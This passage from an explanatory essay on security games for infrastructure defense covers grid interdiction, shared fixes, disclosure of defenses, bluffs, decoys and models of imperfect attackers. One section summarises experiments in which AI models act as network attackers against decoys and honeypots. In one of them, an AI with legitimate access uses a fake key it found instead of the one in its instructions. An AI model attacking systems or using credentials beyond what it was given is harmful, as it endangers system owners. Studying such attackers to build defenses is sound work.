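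Large systems are much harder to solve. In 2006, Brown and colleagues could find the worst attack on a full-scale grid but not the best defense, and in 2014 there was still no standard software for three-step problems. Arguello and colleagues' first version did not finish within 72 hours on one of their small grids, so they reformulated the problem to solve it. They left grids of realistic size for later work. *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (2026) also alternates between attacker and operator, and extends the method to failures that cause other failures.

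Most grid models also simplify the physics, using equations that ignore changes in voltage. Tönges (2025), in *Vulnerability Analysis Evaluating Bilevel Optimal Power Flow Approaches for Multiple Load Cases*, compared this simplification with a more accurate version on a test grid and found that it missed a significant portion of the critical weaknesses. The weaknesses also changed with the pattern of demand. According to *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025), planners must rerun the whole model whenever demand, the attacker's budget or the defender's budget changes. A hardening plan that will last for years should therefore do reasonably well across many runs, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

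These models also end after one attack. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott) studies repeated attacks in which a destroyed site is permanently lost. If the attacker would profit from striking a site again later, covering it can make an immediate strike more attractive, because the site is more likely to survive and can be struck again. In some cases the defender does better by leaving some protection unused.

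### Defenses that work everywhere

Components can depend on each other without a pipe or wire between them. Alderson and colleagues use the term "target groups" for components that one attack can disable together because they rely on the same electricity supply, computers or controls. Suppose the valves on the town's two mains run the same flawed software. An intruder who can make only one attack can now shut both mains and do 100 in damage instead of 40. One software fix protects both mains and brings the worst loss back to 40.

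Some defenses make every site less attractive by the same proportion, so they don't push attacks from one site to another. Border control and intelligence, which Powell treated as a separate case, are defenses of this kind. Repairing software that many operators share has a similar effect, and the free scanning programs for open-source code are meant to lead to such repairs.

Shared fixes still have to be weighed against work at individual sites. In the four-site example, the levelled allocation uses the office's one unit to hold the worst expected loss to 47.1. Suppose a shared fix would use the whole unit and stop a fraction *s* of attacks at every site. The attacker would then choose A, and the expected damage would be 100 × (1 − *s*). The fix is better only if this is below 47.1, so it has to stop more than about 53% of attacks. If protection at each site has diminishing returns, as in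 the hardening example, levelling leaves a loss of 54.2 and the fix has to stop more than about 46%.

A cheaper fix can be much less effective and still be worth buying, because the office can spread the rest of its budget across the sites. The table assumes that protection at a site stops the same share of attacks that get past the fix as it does of other attacks.

| Cost of the shared fix, as a share of the budget | Share of attacks it must stop to be worthwhile |
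|---|---|
| 100% | 53% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 10% | 5% |

The share of attacks that a shared fix must stop to beat levelling also falls as the number of sites grows. If the office had 100 equally valuable sites, levelling would give each a coverage of 0.01, so a fix that used the entire budget would have to stop only a little more than 1% of attacks. This makes shared fixes especially promising for small water utilities, which are too numerous to harden one at a time.

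The case for a shared fix is even stronger if one flaw lets the attacker hit all four sites at once, causing a loss of 250. The best use of the unit at individual sites would then be to cover A completely, which would leave a loss of 150. A shared fix would be better if it stopped more than 40% of attacks.

### Missing installations and other ways in

A shared fix protects only the operators who install it. Suppose the fix uses the whole budget and works perfectly once installed, and each of the four sites installs it with the same probability. If the attacker can't tell which sites have installed it, that probability must exceed 53% for the fix to beat levelling. If the attacker can tell, it attacks the most valuable site that lacks the fix, and the probability must exceed about 76%.

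Having more sites now hurts the defender. If each of 100 equally valuable sites has a 90% chance of installing the fix, an attacker who can check which sites have it will almost certainly find at least one that doesn't. The fix may still prevent most of the harm from a criminal group that attacks as many sites as it can, but it does little against an attacker who needs only one success.

The share of sites with the fix can also be misleading. Three of the four sites have the fix whether only A or only D lacks it, but the attacker can do 100 in damage if A lacks it and 20 if D does. Any engineers left over after the repair should therefore help install the fix at A first, then at B. Installation is likely to be the larger part of the job for operational technology, because maintenance windows are rare.

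Even if a fix is fully installed, the attacker may find another way in. If the next-best route works 60% of the time, a perfect fix to one component reduces successful attacks by only 40%, which is too little to justify spending the whole budget on it. Geller reported that Forescout's AI search of TCP/IP stacks took less than an hour per flaw, so an attacker who loses one route may find another quickly.

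If a site relies on ten components and a flaw in any one of them is enough to get in, fixing nine may do almost nothing to keep attackers out. A funder might do better to fix all the components that one type of plant depends on than to fix the worst flaws in many unrelated products. The blog Schneier on Security (2008) summarized a paper that made a similar argument about terrorism, that protection makes sense only when it is feasible for a whole class of targets and an attack on one of them would have very large consequences.

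Some defenses, such as the plant redesigns Steffenson recommends, work whichever component the intruder uses. If a mechanical relief valve cut the loss from a successful attack on A from 100 to 50, it would do so however the intruder got in. Steffenson argues that such redesigns have become more competitive as defending software has become more expensive, although engineers still have to carry them out one plant at a time.

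## What attackers can observe

The levelled allocation holds up against an attacker who has studied the defenses. Such an attacker might have learned that a defense exists, where it is today, the probabilities that decide where it goes, or how well it works, and some of these would help the attacker much more than others.

Suppose again that the office has one team, which it sends to A, B or C with probabilities 9/17, 7/17 and 1/17. An attacker who has never heard of the team will strike A, the most valuable site, and do 47.1 in damage on average. An attacker who knows the probabilities can't do better, because the average damage is 47.1 at all three sites. But an attacker who also knows where the team is that morning can do about 89 on average, the same as if the team followed a fixed rota.

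Knowing how well a defense works can be worth almost as much. When the office spent its unit on lasting improvements, an attack had a 0.54 chance of success at A, 0.68 at B and 1 at C, and the worst expected loss was 54.2. Now suppose the attacker can test an attack privately beforehand, and that the result for A gives no clue to the result for B. The attacker strikes A if the test succeeds there, otherwise B if it succeeds there, and otherwise C. The expected damage is

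0.542 × 100 + 0.458 × (0.678 × 80 + 0.322 × 50) ≈ 86.4.

In the standard model described by Sinha and colleagues, the attacker knows the probability that each target is covered, but not which targets are covered on a given day. The attacker also knows how well coverage works only on average. Bier makes a similar assumption about lasting improvements, and criticizes earlier models by Major and Woo in which attackers know how effective defenses would be at each target but not which defenses have been installed.

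How well these assumptions fit depends on the defense.

| What the attacker may learn | Monitoring team or patrol | Concrete barrier | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Usually | Yes | Often, by checking the software version |
| Where it is today | Only if the team is visible | Yes, it never moves | Often, site by site |
| The probabilities | After long watching | None to learn | None to learn |
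| How well it works | Rarely | Partly | Often, by testing a private copy |

The standard model suits patrols best. For software, it probably understates what the attacker knows. However, a version number doesn't always show whether a flaw has been fixed, because some suppliers patch old versions without changing the number.

### Attackers with an incomplete view

Someone who watches a patrol gets one observation per site per day. Against the levelled plan, an attacker with few observations can't gain from them, and the attacker's mistakes don't hurt the office. An attacker who confuses A with C still causes 47.1 in damage, and one who picks D causes only 20.

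An attacker's mistakes about coverage matter more when the two sides' interests differ. In the earlier game with two teams and four targets, the defender lowered the coverage of target 1 to 0.4 so that the attacker would prefer it by a margin of 0.2. After 100 days of watching, the attacker's estimate of target 4's coverage is typically off by about 0.05, which shifts the estimated payoff there by about 0.7. The attacker could easily conclude that target 4 is the best choice, and the defender would then lose 4.67 instead of 0.6. Shrinking the payoff error to 0.2 would take more than three years of daily watching. A defender who wants the attacker to respond to small differences in coverage may therefore have to announce the coverage probabilities.

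Attackers may also have to spend money or risk arrest to watch, and even a small expense or risk can undermine a commitment. In the earlier two-by-two game, a follower who expects the coin toss earns the same from either column, so watching isn't worth any expense or risk. But an unwatched leader is then tempted to play Up every time, and a follower who foresees this plays Left. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, Bagwell questioned in 1995 whether committing to a single action has any value when observers see it imperfectly, and later work found that leaders who commit to mixed strategies keep their advantage. The levelled plan avoids the problem in simple security games because it is also a Nash strategy, so the defender has no reason to abandon it when unwatched.

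Some attackers can't see the defender's plan, for instance because the officers are undercover and there is no insider to ask. In a model by Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker can observe the plan with probability *p*. The defender commits to a set of coverage probabilities without knowing whether the attacker can see them. The attacker then chooses a target, either knowing those probabilities or having to guess them.

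If *p* is 1, the game is a Stackelberg game, and if *p* is 0, both sides move at once. If the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy, it is an equilibrium plan for every value of *p*, because no other commitment does better against an attacker who sees the plan and it is a best response to one who can't. A defender with simple schedules therefore doesn't need to estimate *p*.

With rigid schedules, the estimated chance of being observed can matter. In the earlier game, one team must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. If the attacker can observe the plan, guarding targets 1 and 2 half the time is worth 9.5 to the defender, and the Nash plan of always guarding them is worth −2. Switching to the Nash plan therefore loses 11.5 if the attacker can observe it and gains 0.5 if not. The defender should keep to the half-time plan if the chance of being observed is above 1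 in 24, or about 4%.

Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't observe the defender's plan has to work it out from the defender's payoffs, and that assuming attackers can do this is harder to justify in practice than assuming they can watch. Many won't manage it. Suppose some naive attackers assume that nothing is protected and always strike A, while the rest know the office's odds. If the naive share is below about 24%, the levelled allocation is still best. Between 24% and 44%, the office should put 0.625 on A and 0.375 on B. Above 44%, it should put everything on A, where the naive attackers will fail, and accept a loss of 80 at B from the others. A secret defense works only on attackers who don't suspect it, so the office would need good evidence that most attackers are naive before relying on secrecy.

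Experiments by Pita and colleagues, which Korzhyk and colleagues summarize, support some allowance for attackers' limited observations. People played the attacker after seeing only a few of the defender's choices. The defender did better with a plan that allowed for "anchoring", a tendency to start by assuming that all options are equally likely and then adjust that assumption too little.

### The case for publishing

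Bier and her coauthors argue that a defender should generally announce how it has divided its protection. A defender that does so can still choose the division it would have chosen in secret, or it can choose another that steers the attacker somewhere less harmful, so announcing can't leave it worse off.

In Bier's two-site example, the attacker slightly prefers site 1, where the defender would lose 10 from a successful attack, to site 2, where the defender would lose 100. Suppose the defender can halve an attack's chance of success at only one site, at no cost.

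| What the attacker learns | Defender's best plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Improve site 1 with probability 0.55, site 2 otherwise | 13.1 |
| Which site the defender improved | Improve site 2 | 10 |
| Only the odds | Improve site 1 with probability 0.55, site 2 otherwise | 7.25 |

If the attacker learns nothing, about one attack in eight lands on site 2. If the defender announces that site 2 is now safer, the attacker always chooses site 1. The attacker also always chooses site 1 if the defender announces the odds but hides the result of the draw, and then has a 55% chance of finding site 1 improved.

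Announcements can also keep an attacker away altogether. In the earlier example, 1.17 units of hardening pushed every expected gain below the attacker's threshold of 50. If nobody could see that spending, the office would be tempted to save the money, and an attacker who expected this would strike.

Bier discusses what happens when some of the argument's premises fail. One premise is that each extra dollar of protection does a little less than the last, so it is best to spread money smoothly. Air marshals can't be spread that way, because a flight can't have half a marshal. When there are too few for every flight, the defender should hide which flights have them, as the last row of the table suggests. With enough for every flight, visibly armed marshals might deter attackers better than disguised ones.

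For disclosure to help, the defender must also have chosen well which sites to protect. A defender that has fortified unimportant sites and neglected valuable ones would direct attackers to the valuable ones by disclosing its choices. An agency whose grants follow a political formula may therefore have a security reason for secrecy, though secrecy would also hide the bad allocation from voters.

The argument also assumes that attackers already know what each site is worth. A thief looking for confidential files may not know which computer holds them, and heavy protection around one machine is a strong hint. Such a defender can conceal its spending or protect some worthless machines as well. The argument also fails for attackers who seek out well-guarded sites. Bier had not analyzed these exceptions formally and called for models of secrecy to complement her existing model.

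Bier's result applies to a single defender. If every utility advertised its own protection, each would encourage attackers to target its neighbors, which would probably worsen the wasteful race between separate owners. Announcing defenses also helps only if attackers find out in time to change their plans, which is doubtful for security at a one-day event.

If a program that helps water utilities publishes how it divides its money, attackers can infer which utilities haven't received new controllers. Many attackers could find that out by scanning anyway. Publishing details of unrepaired flaws is different because those details help attackers get in.

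### Bluffs and decoys

A defender can also release information selectively, as long as attackers still have reason to believe it. Suppose a plant can monitor on only 40% of days, chosen at random. An intruder gains 100 on an unmonitored day, loses 100 on a monitored day and gets 0 by staying away. With no other information, the intruder expects to gain 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 from an attack, and so attacks every day and succeeds on 60% of days.

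Now the plant displays a warning on every monitored day and on some unmonitored ones. If it bluffs on slightly under two-thirds of unmonitored days, a warning is true just over half the time, and an intruder who ignores it loses on average. Warnings appear on about 80% of days and the intruder attacks only on the other 20%, so a third as many attacks succeed with the same monitoring budget.

If the plant displayed the warning every day, the warning would carry no information and the intruder would go back to attacking daily. The plant therefore has to limit its bluffs, even though each extra one seems harmless. Intruders also have to believe that it does, and they can check only by watching for a long time or by getting caught.

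A *honeypot* is a decoy system with no real use, and a decoy credential is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when someone tries it. If the office could build a copy of A that an attacker couldn't tell from the original, an attacker choosing between the two at random would do 50 in damage on average instead of 100. Half a unit of coverage at A would have the same effect, but the copy requires no work inside the plant. Decoys also reveal intruders, because honest users have little reason to touch them.

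### AI attackers meet decoys

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Carnegie Mellon University for testing decoys on realistic copies of networks. One copy had 50 computers and imitated the network of Equifax, a credit bureau that lost the records of about 143 million Americans in 2017. Another had 45 computers and was based on the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline. The attacker's goal there was to reach 15 devices that control physical equipment.

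In one experiment, an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attacked each defense ten times. It stole data twice when there were no decoys and never against three kinds of decoy defense, where it spent 88% to 92% of its commands on the decoys. The difference in thefts is weak evidence that decoys work, because if they made no difference, both thefts would still fall among the ten attempts without decoys about 6% of the time. The commands spent on decoys are better evidence, but the model is long out of date.

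In tests with scripted attackers, which follow fixed plans, a layered defense of decoy computers, fake passwords that opened them, and fake data inside delayed an imitation of the Equifax attacker by 49%. The same defense delayed an attacker who already knew the network's layout by only 2.5%, because that attacker went straight to the real data and touched the decoys afterwards. In the pipeline network, leaking a false map slowed the attacker with inside knowledge by 54.5% on average. Knowing a network therefore helps an attacker only while that knowledge is accurate, and a defender can sometimes mislead the attacker with false information.

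Delay alone rarely saved the network. The table shows the share of their goals that two scripted attackers reached, averaged over three trials.

| Defense | Equifax-style network | Pipeline-style network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Layered decoys | 86%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Layered decoys with detailed monitoring of each computer | 3%, 0% | 60%, 40% |

Decoys helped mainly when the defender noticed and responded to someone touching one. Even then, the attackers reached about half the devices in the pipeline network. Singer and colleagues present these results as illustrations rather than general conclusions.

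Later experiments used stronger attackers. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read a web application's source code and plan decoys for it. Once a visitor touched a decoy or sent a suspicious request to a spot the model had judged risky, the system redirected all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attackers did not know which flaw they were looking for.

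| Attacker and tasks | Real system breached, no decoys | Real system breached, decoys and copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. It breached none of the real systems in the 31 valid decoy runs on the first set of tasks; another nine runs were missing or invalid. It often found a working attack but used it on the decoy copy. Planning cost about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. The decoy system never mistook a simulated ordinary visitor for an attacker, but that visitor was a simple program that did not log in, search or upload anything.

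Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with one that simply blocks suspicious visitors, so the experiment can't show how much the copy itself adds. They also gave the system an easy way to recognize each attacker. On the internet, attackers would be harder to follow after changing addresses.

Ordinary hardening may protect as well as decoys where it is available. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran 60 sessions in which a small AI model tried to copy protected records. The model succeeded in all 20 sessions where the system leaked a real access key, and in none where the defender had closed the leak or replaced the key with a fake. The fake key also let the defender identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In an earlier trial, a somewhat larger model ignored decoys placed beside an open leak and used the leak. Together with Roh and colleagues' results, this suggests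 that decoys add the most protection where the defender doesn't know about the flaw or can't yet install the fix, as is usual in operational technology. But Roh and colleagues protected web applications, and a convincing copy of a working pump station would be harder to build.

Ghifiardi also found a new kind of false alarm. An AI program with legitimate access used a fake key it came across instead of the correct one in its instructions, and lost access. As more honest users have AI programs do their work, touching a decoy will become weaker evidence of bad intent. A short suspension, such as the 15 minutes Ghifiardi used, limits the harm from these false alarms.

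### Cheap reconnaissance

Carnegie Mellon University describes AI systems that carried out multistage attacks on realistic networks in minutes, for a few tens of dollars. At that price, an attacker can examine hundreds of utilities instead of choosing one from public sources, so it is more realistic to assume that attackers know which sites have installed a particular fix. AI helps them much less in learning the odds used to randomize patrols, because they still have to observe the patrols over many days. It can't reveal tomorrow's patrol assignment if the office doesn't draw it until tomorrow.

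Information that attackers can gather easily isn't always accurate, though. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarizes a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that showed 21 AI models 174 samples of the kind of information an intruder collects, such as file lists. The models marked planted traps for attack 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human security testers. They also identified real weaknesses more often, 77.6% of the time compared with 44%. Decoys drew people's attention away from real weaknesses but had no clear effect of that kind on the models, which marked both for attack. Even when a model had called something a likely trap in its reasoning, it still marked it for attack about 73% of the time.

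hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that the study asked for one judgment at a time and gave the models no tools. This may explain why Singer and colleagues' attacker, which had to act in a live network, wasted most of its commands on decoys. hrbrmstr also notes a conflicting experiment by the company Tracebit, in which telling AI attackers that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. If that result holds up, a defender could gain by announcing that it uses decoys while hiding where they are, much as the office does better by announcing its odds and hiding the draw.

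The greater danger from AI is that attackers will learn how well each defense works. They can buy or download the same software a utility runs and search it for flaws in private, where no decoy can catch them. In the four-site example, such testing raised the expected loss from 54.2 to 86.4. Dividing the unit differently lowers the loss only to about 86.0 at best. Defenses lose less of their value when attackers can't rehearse against them, as with a monitoring team that moves at random or a decoy that exists only on the utility's own network.

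## How attackers choose

So far the attacker has been what game theorists call *perfectly rational*. It works out the expected payoff of striking each target, given that target's coverage, and strikes the one with the highest payoff, even if the next best is only slightly worse.

An attacker is rational in this sense if they choose the target with the highest expected payoff by their own values, whatever those are. Someone who would rather destroy a monument than a power station can therefore be rational, while a thief who only wants money is not if they get tired of comparing banks and settle for the third best.

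How closely real attackers fit the definition probably depends on the crime. An and Tambe, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, treat people who attack airports and ports as highly strategic, because such attacks are rare, have severe consequences and take long planning. Poachers attack often and lose less when they fail, so they plan less carefully, and street thieves plan even less. By that reasoning, a gang that tries stolen passwords at hundreds of water utilities may choose its targets more like a poacher than a terrorist, even though it attacks infrastructure.

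An attacker's mistakes can only help the office under the levelled plan for the four sites, but they can hurt the defender in the earlier game with two teams and four targets. In that game, the attacker's stakes rise from target 1 (win 1 or lose 1) to target 4 (win 10 or lose 5). The standard coverage of 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67 makes all four targets equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender expects −0.50 from an attack on target 1 and −4.67 from one on target 4.

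### Five kinds of imperfect attacker

**Near-best choice.** Some attackers stop looking once they find a target that is good enough. In this model, the attacker may strike any target whose expected payoff is within ε of the best, and the defender plans for the worst of those choices. Here the defender can move coverage from target 1 to the other three, so that the attacker prefers target 1 by a wider margin. Each point of margin lowers the defender's expected payoff by about 0.21, and the margin can reach about 2.4 points. With a margin of 1, the defender expects −0.71 instead of −0.5. Because the model uses a hard cutoff, an attacker willing to give up slightly more than 1 point may still choose target 4, which leaves the defender with −4.36.

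**Anchoring.** The usual formula for this bias, which the experiments by Pita and colleagues allowed for, is

perceived coverage = α × (teams ÷ targets) + (1 − α) × true coverage,

where α is the weight on the starting assumption. Two teams and four targets give a starting value of 0.5, so the attacker underestimates the coverage of target 4. If α is even slightly above zero, target 4 looks best. Lowering the coverage of target 1 to 0.4, as the defender did earlier to break the tie, helps only if α is below about 7%. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested a planning program called Cobra, which allows for both anchoring and near-best choices, with values of α from 0 to 0.37, depending on the game.

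**Prospect theory.** The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed this theory to describe how people choose between gambles. People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and losses hurt them more than equal gains please them. With typical values from earlier experiments, a gain of *C* feels like *C*^0.88 and a loss of *C* feels like −2.25 × *C*^0.88. A probability *x* feels like

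π(*x*) = *x*^γ ÷ (*x*^γ + (1 − *x*)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.64, a 5% chance feels like 12% and a 95% chance feels like 82%. The attacker chooses the target with the highest value of π(1 − *c*) × (felt gain) + π(*c*) × (felt loss), where *c* is the coverage and π converts an actual chance into a felt one. In the example, this value is −0.54 for target 1, −1.63 for target 2, −1.84 for target 3 and −2.35 for target 4, so the attacker picks target 1, where the stakes are lowest.

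**Quantal response.** Here attackers choose better targets more often, but not always. The probability of striking target *t* is

e^(λ*V*(*t*)) ÷ [the sum of e^(λ*V*(*s*)) over all targets *s*],

where *V* is the attacker's expected payoff and λ, the *precision*, measures how sharply the attacker distinguishes good targets from bad ones. Suppose the office's attacker has a precision of 0.05, so that a target 14 points better than another is twice as likely to be chosen. Under the levelled allocation, A, B and C each have a weight of e^(0.05 × 47.1) ≈ 10.5, and D has a weight of e^(0.05 × 20) ≈ 2.7. The attacker therefore strikes A, B and C about 31% of the time each and D about 8%, for an expected loss of

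0.92 × 47.1 + 0.08 × 20 ≈ 44.9.

| Precision | Attacks on A, B and C (each) | Attacks on D | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 40.3 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 8% | 44.9 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2% | 46.5 |
| Infinite | 33% | 0 | 47.1 |

At zero precision, the attacker ignores payoffs and behaves like the lightning in the earlier example, so the office should put everything on A. At infinite precision, the attacker always picks a best target and splits attacks evenly among ties rather than breaking them in the defender's favor.

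A precision of 0.05 is plausible for people. Yang and colleagues estimated 0.55 and 0.76 from two sets of experiments in which the largest prize was 10. These estimates correspond to 0.055 and 0.076 when the largest prize is 100. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) gives a range from the behavioral literature that converts to 0.04–0.16.

The office could exploit the attacker's mistakes, but it would gain little. The best plan against an attacker with a precision of 0.05 puts about 0.57 of the unit on A and 0.43 on B, and leaves C unprotected. It lowers the expected loss from 44.9 to 44.4, but a perfectly rational attacker would strike C and cause a loss of 50. Switching to this plan is worthwhile only if the office is at least 86% sure that the attacker is this imprecise.

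**Subjective utility.** Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the quantal response formula but replaced the expected payoff with a simple weighted sum:

−9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty,

where the reward is what the attacker gets at an uncovered target and the penalty, a negative number, is what the attacker gets at a covered one. They estimated the weights from the choices of 33 people. Adding a probability to a prize makes no sense as a calculation of expected value, as they acknowledge, but it may describe people who use rules of thumb. Ten more percentage points of coverage cut a target's odds by 63%, while one more point of reward raises them by 45%. An attacker like this is drawn to weakly guarded targets even when they aren't worth much.

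Applied to the two-team game with the standard coverage, the models disagree about almost everything.

| Model of the attacker | Target struck | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational, ties broken for the defender | 1 | −0.50 |
| Near-best, worst case | 4 | −4.67 |
| Anchored | 4 | −4.67 |
| Prospect theory | 1 | −0.50 |
| Quantal response, any finite precision | 25% each | −2.08 |
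| Subjective utility | 9%, 45%, 18% and 28% for targets 1 to 4 | −2.36 |

### What people did in the experiments

Yang and colleagues tested defense plans with an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Each player saw eight gates and knew that three were guarded. The screen showed the probability that each gate was guarded and what both sides would gain or lose there. The player then chose one gate to attack. The study used seven sets of payoffs with ten defense plans for each, and at least 80 online workers played each combination. They earned 50 cents plus a cent per point.

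Only about a third of choices matched the prediction for a perfectly rational attacker. Prospect theory did slightly worse. The most likely gate under quantal response is the same one a perfectly rational attacker would choose, so that prediction was wrong just as often, but quantal response came much closer to the overall distribution of choices. The defender earned significantly more with plans based on quantal response than with the plan for a perfectly rational attacker in six of the seven payoff sets, and significantly more than with Cobra in five.

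With one set of payoffs, the plan for a perfectly rational attacker made all eight gates worth about 1.65 points to the player. If players had broken the tie in the defender's favor, the defender would have expected about 2.7. Instead, 36% chose gate 8, which had a prize of only 2 but was guarded just 7% of the time. An attack there was the worst outcome for the defender, who averaged about −1.6. The quantal response plan raised gate 8's coverage to 18%. Under that plan, 6% of players chose the gate and the defender averaged about 0.2.

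Cobra's cutoff also failed in the way the two-team example suggests. With another set of payoffs, it left a gate with a prize of 1 unguarded because the prize seemed too small to attract anyone. About 14% of players took the guaranteed point, and the defender lost 6 points each time.

Yang and colleagues then added a term to the quantal response formula that makes an attack on the least-guarded gate more likely. In four new payoff sets, the resulting plans did significantly better in the two where losing that gate carried a large penalty and about the same in the other two. This is consistent with the heavy weight on coverage in Nguyen and colleagues' formula. However, *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* tested these models on a game about street crime and found that people weighed probabilities in a way that contradicted prospect theory. Even so, a combination of that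 theory with the subjective-utility model predicted their choices better still.

### Guarding against mistakes without predicting them

A defender could also prepare for mistakes without a theory of why people make them. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called Match. It still assumes that the attacker has a best target, but for every other target *t* it requires

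*U*(best) − *U*(*t*) ≤ β × [*V*(best) − *V*(*t*)],

where *U* is the defender's expected payoff and *V* is the attacker's. The left side is what the defender loses if the attacker strikes *t* instead of the best target, and the right side is β times what the attacker loses by doing so. With β = 1, a mistake that costs the attacker 0.1 can cost the defender no more than 0.1. If β is very large, the condition has almost no effect except to break ties, and the answer is the ordinary equilibrium. If β is zero, the defender ignores the attacker's preferences and makes the worst possible choice as harmless as it can.

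The table compares five plans for the two-team game. The imprecise attacker follows quantal response with a precision of 0.76. This is the higher of Yang and colleagues' two estimates and fits the scale of payoffs in this game.

| Plan | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Payoff against a perfectly rational attacker | Payoff against an imprecise attacker | Payoff if the attacker strikes target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
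| Equilibrium with a margin of 0.2 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 | −0.60 | −2.05 | −4.67 |
| Near-best, margin of 1 | 0.29, 0.43, 0.57, 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.70 | −4.36 |
| Match, β = 1 | 0.26, 0.40, 0.53, 0.82 | −0.74 | −1.27 | −3.47 |
| Best against the imprecise attacker | 0.02, 0.46, 0.61, 0.91 | −0.98 | −1.14 | −2.72 |
| Match, β = 0 | 0, 0.50, 0.50, 1 | −1.00 | −1.21 | −2.00 |

Match with β = 1 leaves the defender 0.14 worse off than the first plan if the attacker is perfectly rational and 0.78 better off if the attacker is imprecise. When breaking a tie, a defender needs a margin wider than 0.2 against people as imprecise as these players, because a margin of 0.2 gives almost no protection. All of the safer plans give up some payoff in this game, but the loss is small, at most 0.5 relative to the ideal equilibrium payoff of −0.5.

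Yang and colleagues note that in zero-sum games the plan for a perfectly rational attacker, Cobra's plan and the worst-case plan are identical, so there is no such loss. The levelled allocation for the four sites is therefore already the robust one, and an office with roughly the same priorities as its attackers can plan without modelling their psychology.

Robust planning is harder in other kinds of Stackelberg games. Bulinski and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard, where the leader assumes the follower will choose the near-best response that hurts the leader most, but they warn that the available methods don't scale to large games. Match avoids this scaling problem in security games, where it runs far faster than the program that plans against quantal response.

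Researchers at the University of Southern California ran most of these experiments, and each new method beat the last. The table shows how many payoff sets had one plan earning the defender significantly more than the other. All players except the experts were online workers.

| Comparison | First plan better | No clear difference | Second plan better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match against quantal response, 8 gates | 42 | 52 | 6 |
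| Subjective utility against Match, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, with intelligence experts as players | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Subjective utility against Match, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The same, with weights refitted to 24 gates | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Match's success in the first row came from a test with 363 players and 104 sets of payoffs, of which the row counts the 100 new ones. Quantal response failed a statistical test of fit in 83 of those 100. To check whether a badly chosen precision was to blame, Pita and colleagues estimated a new one for each of 15 payoff sets in which Match had won. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. With these values, quantal response still failed the test of fit in all 15 sets, and Match was still significantly better in eight and never significantly worse.

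Nguyen and colleagues' subjective-utility formula fitted the data much better, passing the same kind of test in 51% of payoff sets, against 8% for ordinary quantal response. But when they gave Match the same formula and a tuned β, their own method's advantage shrank to five wins and three losses out of 22. Most of the improvement probably came from knowing how strongly players react to coverage, rather than from the choice of method. They also picked payoff sets for which the competing plans differed, so the gap would be smaller in a typical game.

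The expert players were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Their estimated precision was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, so they chose better but still far from perfectly. The subjective-utility plan did better against them than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 payoff sets, significantly so in 19, but its advantage over Match was much less clear. The experts also gave penalties more weight than the online workers did (0.35 versus 0.15). Nguyen and colleagues had too little access to the experts to test a plan that used the experts' own weights.

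These results support allowing for attackers' mistakes, but they don't show which mistakes a water utility's attackers would make. The players were intelligence officers playing for points, not criminals, and the game showed them every probability. The weights changed with the players and with the number of gates. Refitting them for 24 gates took 388 recorded choices, and no state office has records of that many comparable attacks on its own plants. Wildlife protection agencies often have such records and can fit these models to poachers' behavior. Yang and colleagues suggest that a defender without data should start close to the standard equilibrium and adjust later, but the two-team example suggests that Match is a safer start when the two sides' interests differ.

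Some experiments now study people with the skills of real intruders. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes data from professionals attacking simulated company networks, and *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) uses such data to test whether people's measured biases predict their tactics. These attacks are much closer to a real intrusion than choosing a gate is, but the experiments concern what attackers do inside one network more than which network they pick.

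Attackers may also spread their attacks because they are averse to risk, not because they make mistakes. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, modeled attackers who dislike uncertainty about conditions they can't know in advance. Such an attacker may strictly prefer to divide attacks among targets, as a cautious investor divides money among shares. In experiments using wildlife-protection data, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender did better by moving patrols to match. An analyst who fitted quantal response to these attackers would estimate a low precision and might wrongly conclude that they were careless.

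### Do AI agents choose like people?

No published experiment seems to have had language models choose among several guarded targets, as people did in the gate game. The closest evidence comes from other games, and much of it concerns skills that this kind of attacker doesn't need.

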